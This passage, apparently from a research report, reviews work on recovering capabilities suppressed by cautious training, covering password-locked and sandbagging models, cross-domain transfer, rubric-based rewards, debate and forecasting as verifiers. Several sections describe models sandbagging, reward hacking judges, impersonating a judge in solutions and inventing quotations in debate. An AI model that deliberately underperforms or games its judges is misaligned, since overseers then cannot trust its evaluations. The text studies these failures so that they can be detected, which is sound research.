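Training in one domain can improve another, which researchers call transfer, although relearning one mathematics problem can also damage neighbouring skills. If transfer were strong enough, a developer could restore mathematics and programming, where checking is easy, and let strategy or research judgement recover without direct training. The evidence suggests that this works best for abilities the model already has but is not using. Most of that evidence comes from reinforcement learning, whereas vetted reintroduction relies on fine-tuning on demonstrations, which did much worse in the two studies that compared the methods.

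### Suppressed ability and ability never learned

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical questions, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring those answers out. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

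Cautious training could suppress an ability the model has or keep the model from learning it at all. Suppose a model proposes a certain negotiating tactic once in 200 attempts, and the overseer gives it a low score each time. Training will make the tactic rarer still, but the model probably still knows how to carry it out, so the ability is suppressed. Now suppose the tactic works only in combination with several others, which a model would discover over thousands of rounds of practice. The cautious model never had that practice, so it never learned the tactic. Both cases count as forgone capability, but the second is closer to AlphaGo's move 37.

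A few demonstrations may be enough to release a suppressed ability because they only have to show the model which of its existing behaviours to use. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. The number of bits needed to encode an answer is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, so surprising answers cost more. For $n$ demonstrations with questions $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, the measure can be written as

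$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2 p_n(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the model just before it trains on example $i$, and $p_n$ is the model at the end. The total is the information that the weights have absorbed from the examples. Suppose an answer costs 100 bits at first and 20 bits at the end. If a single demonstration brings the cost down, the total is 80 bits. If the cost falls steadily over 1,000 demonstrations, the total is about 40,000 bits, and the model has probably learned something new.

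The training method does not settle whether training drew out an existing capability or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that very good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that has to keep the model close to its starting point may only amplify existing behaviour.

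### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues studied suppressed ability by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the capability given up under cautious training in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Slow progress is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

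Training on one domain also restored hidden ability in another. Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked one model's abilities in both programming and mathematics, then trained it on 512 demonstrations from only one of the two. This usually recovered about as much ability as demonstrations drawn from both, even when each domain had its own password. If cautious training suppresses abilities in a similarly uniform way, restoring mathematical ability could restore many other abilities too.

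However, demonstrations from a domain that had not been locked were not very effective. This could be a problem for vetted reintroduction. Cautious training may leave formal mathematics largely intact, in which case demonstrations of proofs might do little to restore the abilities that it did suppress.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations often stayed far below their hidden level of ability, no matter how many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating. An explorer could supply better demonstrations than people can, but in an open-ended domain someone still has to recognise that they are better.

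The strong behaviour may also have been easier to recover than an ability hidden for other reasons, because the researchers had specifically trained it into the model. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform, likewise warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with their own reasons for underperforming. Its tests covered only benchmarks with clear correct answers.

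Later results on password-locked models conflict. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which covers eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, still describes fine-tuning as the most reliable way to recover hidden ability by changing a model's weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports much poorer results on two locked Mistral models. Fine-tuning all the weights brought their average accuracy to only 28% and 18%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt brought it to 58% and 51%, so the ability was clearly present and fine-tuning mostly failed to release it. The first model's results had a standard deviation of 17 points across five trials, so the outcome may depend heavily on training details.

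### From mathematics to conversation

Password-locked models already have the ability that training is meant to recover. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models that had not been locked, and measured how far the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning spread from mathematics to open-ended conversation. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the training questions and the reward together. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, keeping the learning algorithm and the number of prompts the same.

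Each run used 5,000 prompts from one source or a mixture. The mathematics prompts were competition problems, and the web prompts were questions from many fields, mostly scientific, with known answers. The chat prompts were everyday requests, such as finding affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Either a verifier rewarded only a correct final answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer.

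The main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. MATH500 and HumanEval test mathematics and programming. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval also adjusts its score for the length of the answers.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
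|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
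| Fine-tuning on mathematics demonstrations | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning on chat demonstrations | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved conversation a great deal, though much less than training on conversation did. If the chat-trained model is the ceiling, the shares of the open-ended gain that mathematics captured on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are

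$$\frac{29.9-4.3}{61.2-4.3}\approx 0.45\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{64.2-26.5}{79.4-26.5}\approx 0.71$$

These shares have the same form as the recovery fraction, although these models had not lost anything.

Changing only the reward on mathematics problems raised the AlpacaEval score slightly, from 29.9 to 34.3, while the same change on web questions added almost 13 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when answers to a question can differ in more than the final result. General-Reasoner-4B scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, even though another team trained it with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions.

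Transfer from chat to mathematics was nearly complete. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, yet the chat-trained model scored within a point of the mathematics-trained one on MATH500 and on HumanEval. It did somewhat worse on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, at 11.7% against 14.3%. This complicates vetted reintroduction, because the training that transferred best used the kind of reward that is easiest to exploit.

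The order of training also mattered. Training on chat and then on mathematics with a verifier lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 but left Arena-Hard almost unchanged. Restoring mathematics last might therefore undo some of the conversational ability a model had regained.

### How much depends on the starting model

Some of the apparent transfer probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers, which helps it win more comparisons on every subject. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the untrained model's responses ran on until they hit the length limit. After training on mathematics with a verifier, 3.2% did.

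Yin and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with two other models. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training on mathematics achieved about 43% of the open-ended gain on AlpacaEval and 59% on Arena-Hard. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, it achieved only 17% and 6%. A conservatively trained model could presumably follow instructions too, so the Llama result may be the better guide. But Llama also improved little in mathematics, from 43.6 to 46.8 on MATH500, so there was less improvement to transfer.

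The size of the gap also depends on the judge. The chat-trained model was optimized against a reward model whose preferences may resemble the judge's, which could make the ceiling too high. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained model shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard.

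The experiments also tested tasks very unlike strategy or research. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and answered single messages rather than carrying out long tasks. Most configurations ran only once. A judge can prefer an answer about hotels for reasons unrelated to whether a business plan would work.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about transfer from mathematics and code. They compared 18 public models before and after reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests that included legal, financial and medical questions.

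Because those models differed in many other ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse on the legal, financial and medical group. The copy trained on general knowledge improved at mathematics but also got worse on that group, even though it was meant to be the copy's own domain. One possible reason is that law, finance and medicine have little in common, so practice in one does not help much with another.

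Hu and colleagues' results may differ from Yin and colleagues' partly because the two studies started from different models. Hu and colleagues' model had already learned to reason from a larger model's solutions, so it probably had less untapped ability for mathematics training to bring out. Their tests also require knowledge of law or medicine, which mathematics training does not teach. Both studies found that training on less structured material improves mathematics more than training on mathematics improves performance on less structured material.

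Other experiments fit the idea that transfer mostly brings out abilities a model already has. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four domains raised Qwen3-4B-Base's MATH500 score by roughly 20 points, even when that domain was puzzles. Logic and puzzle skills improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, code and science gained the most from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables gained little. The last three are less common in pretraining text. Even in mathematics and code, easier benchmarks benefited much more than hard ones.

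On this view, training on mathematics should improve ordinary conversation, because the base model was trained on so much conversation. Training on proofs would not help with a strategy that no human has described, because the base model would have no existing capability for that training to release.

### Teaching by demonstration

Fine-tuning on demonstrations worked poorly in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. After three passes over 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, the model's MATH500 score fell from 71.6 to 65.8, and its two conversation scores barely changed. Fine-tuning on chat demonstrations did worse, lowering both conversation scores.

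Not all of this was lost ability. The model trained on mathematics demonstrations scored 10.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Guessing would get about 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination nearly doubled, to 14.8%, so it had learned something from the demonstrations.

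*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to vetted reintroduction because its demonstrations were checked for correctness. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the solutions with correct final answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on these solutions, and separately trained another copy of the base model by reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for correct answers.

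The two methods produced similar gains in mathematics. Demonstrations that included the larger model's long reasoning raised the average over four benchmarks from 27.7 to 49.8, and reinforcement learning raised it to 53.8. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, the average fell from 45.7 to 21.1 with demonstrations but rose to 53.2 with reinforcement learning. Demonstrations lowered the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3.

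The fine-tuned model had evidently learned the teacher's style as well as its mathematics. When Huan and colleagues asked for a short resignation email, fine-tuning had changed the ranking of 158 tokens in the response, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were words of deliberation such as "wait" and "alternatively". In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own text, so there is less pressure to change how it writes about everything else.

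Checking the final answer cannot prevent this kind of damage, since every demonstration was correct. Removing the long deliberation from the demonstrations helped only a little. The average on those four tests was 29.0, still far below the starting point, and mathematics rose only to 32.3. However, Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, without any familiar material to limit the damage. Their student was also a base model, and a model that had already been through cautious training might retain its other skills better.

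### Recovery only on the practised courses

An experiment with a simulated car shows how narrow recovery can be when a model has really lost an ability. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) started with a small network that could drive five courses. The first two required only lane following, the third added pedestrians, the fourth replaced them with a stop sign, and the fifth had both. The researchers then pruned the network, removing 91.6% of its parameters, and it failed all five courses.

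Two copies of the pruned network were retrained to imitate the original, differing only in the driving situations they practised on. The copy that practised only on the fifth course recovered the ability to drive the fourth and fifth, completing every attempt, but completed none on the first three. The copy that practised on a balanced set from all five courses recovered the ability to drive all of them.

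The first copy's failure is surprising because the fifth course also requires the car to stay in its lane. Mastering the hardest course did not bring back the easier skills it seemed to include. Similarly, when a model can again write difficult proofs, its developer should test directly whether it also reasons well again about simpler everyday matters.

The pruning experiment is only an analogy for cautious training. The pruned network had 6,210 parameters, and each copy made just eight attempts at each course. Pruning also removes capacity, whereas cautious training leaves the whole network in place, so a language model may have much more capability left to recover. The experiment also had no overseer or verifier.

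The recovered skills were also easier to lose. When Irfan and colleagues converted the fully recovered network to 8-bit numbers to make it run faster, it failed both courses with a stop sign. In the failed runs, the car stopped correctly at the line but never set off again. The original network passed all five courses after the same conversion. If recovered abilities in language models are similarly fragile, developers would need to retest them after any later training or compression.

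## Rubrics, model judges and delayed outcomes as substitute verifiers

Because training on mathematics may do little for strategy or research judgement, a developer who wants those abilities back will probably have to check demonstrations in those domains directly. Those domains have no equivalent of a proof checker, but the developer can score demonstrations against a list of criteria, ask a judge (perhaps after a debate), or wait to see how things turn out. All of these methods catch some bad demonstrations, but it is much less clear that they can identify a good strategy the overseer did not understand.

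### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, such as the most likely diagnosis or a warning not to drive, and gives each criterion a weight. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. If $g_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

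*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that comparing an answer with a known solution is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion. In mathematics, that criterion is easy to check and covers nearly everything, but in medicine the judge may get $g_k$ wrong and the rubric may leave out something important.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using one judge model for the reward and three stronger models as a reference panel. Before training, the weaker of two judges, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its medical judgements and 19.8% of its scientific ones. These are shares of all judgements, so the false acceptance rates must be higher. If half the criteria were unmet, the rates would be about 21% and 40%.

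Training made the errors more frequent. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by the whole panel. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to accept an answer that did only one of two things a criterion required. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a second judge would miss many of the errors the first one missed.

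The stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and the model learned to include more. It is much harder to list every way an answer might mislead than to list what it should include.

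An unfamiliar strategy would do badly under a rubric that credits only the merits its author thought of. It may also lose marks for omitting steps that a conventional answer would include. This problem is worse when the reward is based on an existing good answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts keywords from a reference answer and rewards the model for using them in the same order. Part of the reward also comes from code that checks features like length and formatting. On one 3-billion-parameter model, this method raised the average score over five open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 31.1, slightly above what fine-tuning achieved with ten times as many examples. But the method requires someone to have a good answer already. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would have scored nothing against a reference written by a professional who would have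 played elsewhere.

### The generation-verification gap

A reader may know which of two stories is better without being able to write either. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the corresponding property of a model as the generation-verification gap. Let $\bar G$ be the average quality of a single answer, and $\bar V^{(N)}$ the average quality of the answer that the model picks as the best of $N$ attempts. The model has a gap if, for some $N$,

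$$\bar V^{(N)}-\bar G>0$$

With two attempts, the gap is the product of two quantities:

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\mu\,\nu,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big],\qquad \nu=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big]}$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the attempts, and $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. $\mu$ measures how much the model's answers vary in quality, and $\nu$ measures how much better than chance the judge is, giving more weight to larger differences. If two answers typically differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$.

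Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealised training step that rewards the judge's preferred answers raises average quality by about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Gap}$, where $\beta$ is the size of the step. $\mathrm{Gap}$ falls to zero, and progress stops, if the answers all become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the judge comes to prefer worse answers, $\mathrm{Gap}$ is negative and further training lowers quality.

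### Rubric Curriculum RL

Motwani and colleagues used the gap to improve a model's fiction without human feedback or a stronger teacher. A frozen copy of the starting model judged eight attempts at the same story in pairs, and each attempt's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The judge compared attempts on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion with half the total weight and split the other half equally among the older ones.

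Criteria are added in stages because a model can overdo any one of them. Models trained on a single criterion kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. With a complete but fixed rubric, the reward also kept rising while the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5.2, levelled off at 55–65%. Some of these stories contained stray symbols in the middle of sentences. With pairwise comparisons and staged criteria, the win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300.

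Three professional annotators compared stories from the trained and original versions of Qwen3-4B and preferred the trained version's 70.5% of the time. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the annotators had played no part in the training. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the method raised scores by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed, the gains were 25.4% and 7.5%.

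The HealthBench results are harder to interpret. Motwani and colleagues built their 13 training criteria from the benchmark's own rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning what the benchmark rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that about 76% of the weight in those rubrics is on criteria that reward including something. In their experiments, a model could score higher on those criteria while its answers became less accurate.

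### Familiar quality and unfamiliar strategies

Rubric Curriculum RL improved an open-ended skill but did not test whether the method could recover forgone capability. The model had not lost any capability to cautious training, and there was no explorer. The model probably learned to do more reliably what it could already recognise as good. This is encouraging for recovering abilities that cautious training has suppressed, rather than abilities the model never learned.

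A judge might also recover some strategies that an equally skilled overseer had blocked, because a finished piece of work is easier to assess than its first step. For example, an overseer who approves a story scene by scene may reject an odd opening, while a judge who reads the whole story can see that later scenes justify it. This advantage disappears if the judge still cannot see the strategy's merit in the finished work, as might happen with a business plan that succeeds for reasons the judge cannot follow.

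Training against a judge can even raise average quality while removing the best strategies. Suppose that in 95% of pairs, two ordinary answers differ by 0.1 and the judge picks the better one 80% of the time. In the other 5%, one answer uses an unfamiliar strategy that makes it better by 0.5, but the judge picks it only 20% of the time. Then

$$\mathrm{Gap}=0.95\times0.1\times0.3+0.05\times0.5\times(-0.3)=0.021$$

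The gap is positive, so average quality improves at first. But the unfamiliar strategy loses four out of five comparisons, and training makes it rarer. A developer who tracked only the average would think the training had succeeded. If the same judge were used to vet an explorer's demonstrations, it would reject most of the valuable ones.

The opposite error is to accept work that only looks good. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before answering train better models than judges that do not. Yet with enough training, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes a policy that was trained under reasoning judges and also fooled the judge reserved for evaluation. The policy reached an 89.6%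 win rate in creative writing. A high win rate from a model judge is therefore weak evidence of quality unless people agree with it.

Developers may be able to detect some of this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to see when a model starts exploiting them. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments with eight planted biases, in which models exploited six, after between 68 and 478 training steps. An auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs. Real judges have biases that nobody planted, so the detection rate in practice is uncertain.

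### Debate as an aid to the judge

A judge who cannot assess a strategy alone might be able to do so with help. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI systems argue for opposing positions and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that an opponent will point out flaws the judge would have missed.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this during reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A Gemini model solved mathematics problems and a smaller Gemini model judged the solutions. The researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation. When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to cheat, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, which earned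 reward when the judge rejected the solution.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx0.45$$

of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This may matter more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

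However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Limits of up to 150 words kept the debates balanced, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that these limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point.

In the same study, hacking developed faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it scored one solution at a time. But in Motwani and colleagues' experiments, comparing stories in pairs generally worked better than scoring them individually. This may be because a preference for style does more harm in mathematics, where an elegant solution can be wrong, than in fiction, where style is much of what readers want.

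Debate also seems better at exposing mistakes than at showing that an unusual solution is correct. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whichever it was. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when asked for its own verdict. An advocate for a strategy like move 37 would face this difficulty, because the judge's own assessment would go against it.

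*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a similar asymmetry on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved the judge's verdicts. It cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to report the critic's objections instead of checking them.

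If 5% of candidates are good and the judge accepts 90% of those, lowering the false acceptance rate from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the share of accepted candidates that are good from 19% to 28%. Elasky and colleagues got most of the benefit from a single critique, so a developer could apply this check to a large collection. The check would not recover good strategies the judge had wrongly rejected.

### Human judges and questions without answers

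Debate may help human judges more than model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an obscure technology, before and after reading a debate. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after an exchange with a single AI advocate.

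An accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than a coin toss. Weighted voting by several people raised it to 65.3%. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance. When panels of similar judges deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is another reason not to build a vetting panel from copies of one model.

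These earlier experiments all used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. But without correct answers, an experiment can show which side persuaded the judge but not whether the judge ended up closer to the truth. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. both leave open whether their results extend to such tasks. Apart from the analogy with mathematics and code, there is little reason yet to think that debate can vet a strategy in a domain with no reference answer.

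*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person checking a model's claims over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these error rates are at most 20% and 10% per round. A false claim then survives one round at most 30% of the time, and three independent rounds at most 2.7% of the time. Someone could estimate such rates for a claim about a company's accounts, but nobody knows them for the claim that a research agenda is promising. The rounds for that claim would also hardly be independent if the same misunderstanding affected each one.

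### Forecasts that resolve

Some judgements that are hard to check today become easy to check later. Forecasts turn out to be right or wrong, as do the predictions that a strategy memo usually contains. Waiting does not settle every question, since experts may still disagree after several years about whether a research agenda was sound. When it does, the outcome can serve as a verifier that persuasive writing cannot influence.

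A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is $r$, the expected score is

$$r(1-p)^2+(1-r)p^2=(p-r)^2+r(1-r)$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast, so a forecaster does best by stating $p=r$. A forecaster who exaggerates to impress a reader will do worse on average.

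Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often have models forecast past events while withholding later information. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model could search the web, but only for material published before a cutoff date. Training improved its calibration (the match between its stated probabilities and how often events happened) by 30–40%, and it learned to make fewer searches. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. With so few questions, that difference is too small to establish which model forecasts better. *AlphaBet* (2026) gets more data from each event by using its outcome to score forecasts made on several earlier dates.

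Replays work only if the answer is hidden from the model. *OracleProto* (2026) describes two leaks that a date filter misses. The wording of a question may presuppose what happened, or the news may appear before the official resolution date. For one question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race was dated the last day the model was allowed to search. Leaks don't always ruin a result, though. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) audited 1,024 background summaries and found market prices, or figures close to them, in eight. It calculated that these could have changed the comparison between models by at most 0.039, when the gap was 0.2 to 0.3.

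Training on live forecasts prevents answers from leaking to the model but loses some training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on questions about the next day. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. If answers about messier events tend to arrive late, the model will get less practice on those events.

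### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems may now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the two groups. A test of equal accuracy found no significant difference between Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The confidence intervals were wide, however, and the result does not show that they are equally accurate.

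Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving and the statistical adjustment between the two becomes less reliable. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions other parity claims, which are based on replays of resolved questions, because many of those studies report leaks.

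*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) contains the more worrying result for vetting strategies. It analyses ForecastBench's market questions, for which entrants receive the current market price. As of 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the median superforecaster came close. A model can apparently get an excellent score by staying near what the crowd already believes. An unfamiliar strategy is valuable because the crowd has not seen its merit, so such a forecaster might mark it down for the same reason the overseer did.

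### Scoring a plan by its result

Using outcomes to vet plans is harder than using them to score forecasts. An election's result doesn't depend on what a model predicted, so thousands of models can learn from it. A plan has an outcome only if somebody carries it out, and nobody sees what the rejected alternatives would have achieved. Testing plans against historical records has the same limitation, because the records cover only plans that people tried.

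Luck also makes outcomes a less reliable test of a strategy. Suppose good strategies succeed 60% of the time and ordinary ones 40%, and 5% of an explorer's strategies are good. If a developer tries each strategy once and accepts the successes, only about 7% of the accepted set will be good. If the developer tries each one ten times and requires at least eight successes, the share rises to about 42%, but the test rejects five-sixths of the good strategies. Running ten trials is feasible for an advertising campaign but rarely for a merger.

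Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to train a forecaster on past events and use it to predict how a proposed plan would turn out. The overseer can ask about side effects as well as success, for example whether a regulator would object within two years. This resembles the prediction market that Farquhar and colleagues include among the ways to give approval. Such forecasts reduce the risk of approving a plan for its attractive goal while overlooking its methods, but only to the extent that the forecaster is accurate about plans unlike any in its training data. As with simulated designs, the highest-scoring plans will often be ones the forecaster has overrated.

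### When outcomes bring the exploits back

Choosing demonstrations by their results brings back some of the incentive to cheat that conservative oversight removes. Waiting six months to measure the results doesn't help if the measure is sales, because misleading customers can raise sales for longer than that.

How much damage this does depends on how often selection happens. Suppose that, of 100 strategies, 5 are exploits that succeed 90% of the time, 20 are good and succeed 60% of the time, and 75 are ordinary and succeed 40% of the time. Keeping the successes once raises the exploits' share from 5% to about 10%. Repeating the selection ten times, which is a crude model of reinforcement learning, raises it to

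$$\frac{5\times0.9^{10}}{5\times0.9^{10}+20\times0.6^{10}+75\times0.4^{10}}\approx93\%$$

Vetted reintroduction selects only once, but if the explorer's own reward resembled the delayed outcome, its training has already done the other rounds.

Replayed forecasts carry less of this risk because a model cannot change an event that is already over. The model can cheat only by finding the answer, and developers can check for that. A model that forecasts live events and can also act in the world might learn to make its predictions come true. It therefore seems wise to train forecasters on past events, and to keep a model that forecasts future events away from tools that could influence those events.

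For plans, the overseer can judge the methods before anyone knows the result, and the developer can then use the result only to reject plans. That way, success never excuses a method the overseer found objectionable. But this rule also blocks any strategy whose methods nobody can judge without knowing that it works, and cautious training gave up many such strategies.

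## Strategy, persuasion and research judgment

Strategy, persuasion and research judgment each have parts that a developer can check and parts that nobody can. In research, for example, a benchmark can show that one method beats another, but not that the problem was worth working on. Capability lost to cautious training should be easiest to recover in the checkable parts. In some of the other parts, it isn't clear that unrestricted training would have produced any capability to recover.

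### AlphaZero's chess concepts

In chess, as in Go, the result of a game can show that a plan the overseer would have rejected was good. It is less obvious that a player who did not find the plan can learn the idea behind it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

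A concept in this study is a direction in the network's internal activity, which the researchers found by mathematical optimisation. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and another network could learn it from examples. The examples were chess positions that expressed the concept, paired with AlphaZero's solutions.

The grandmasters then tried some such positions as puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

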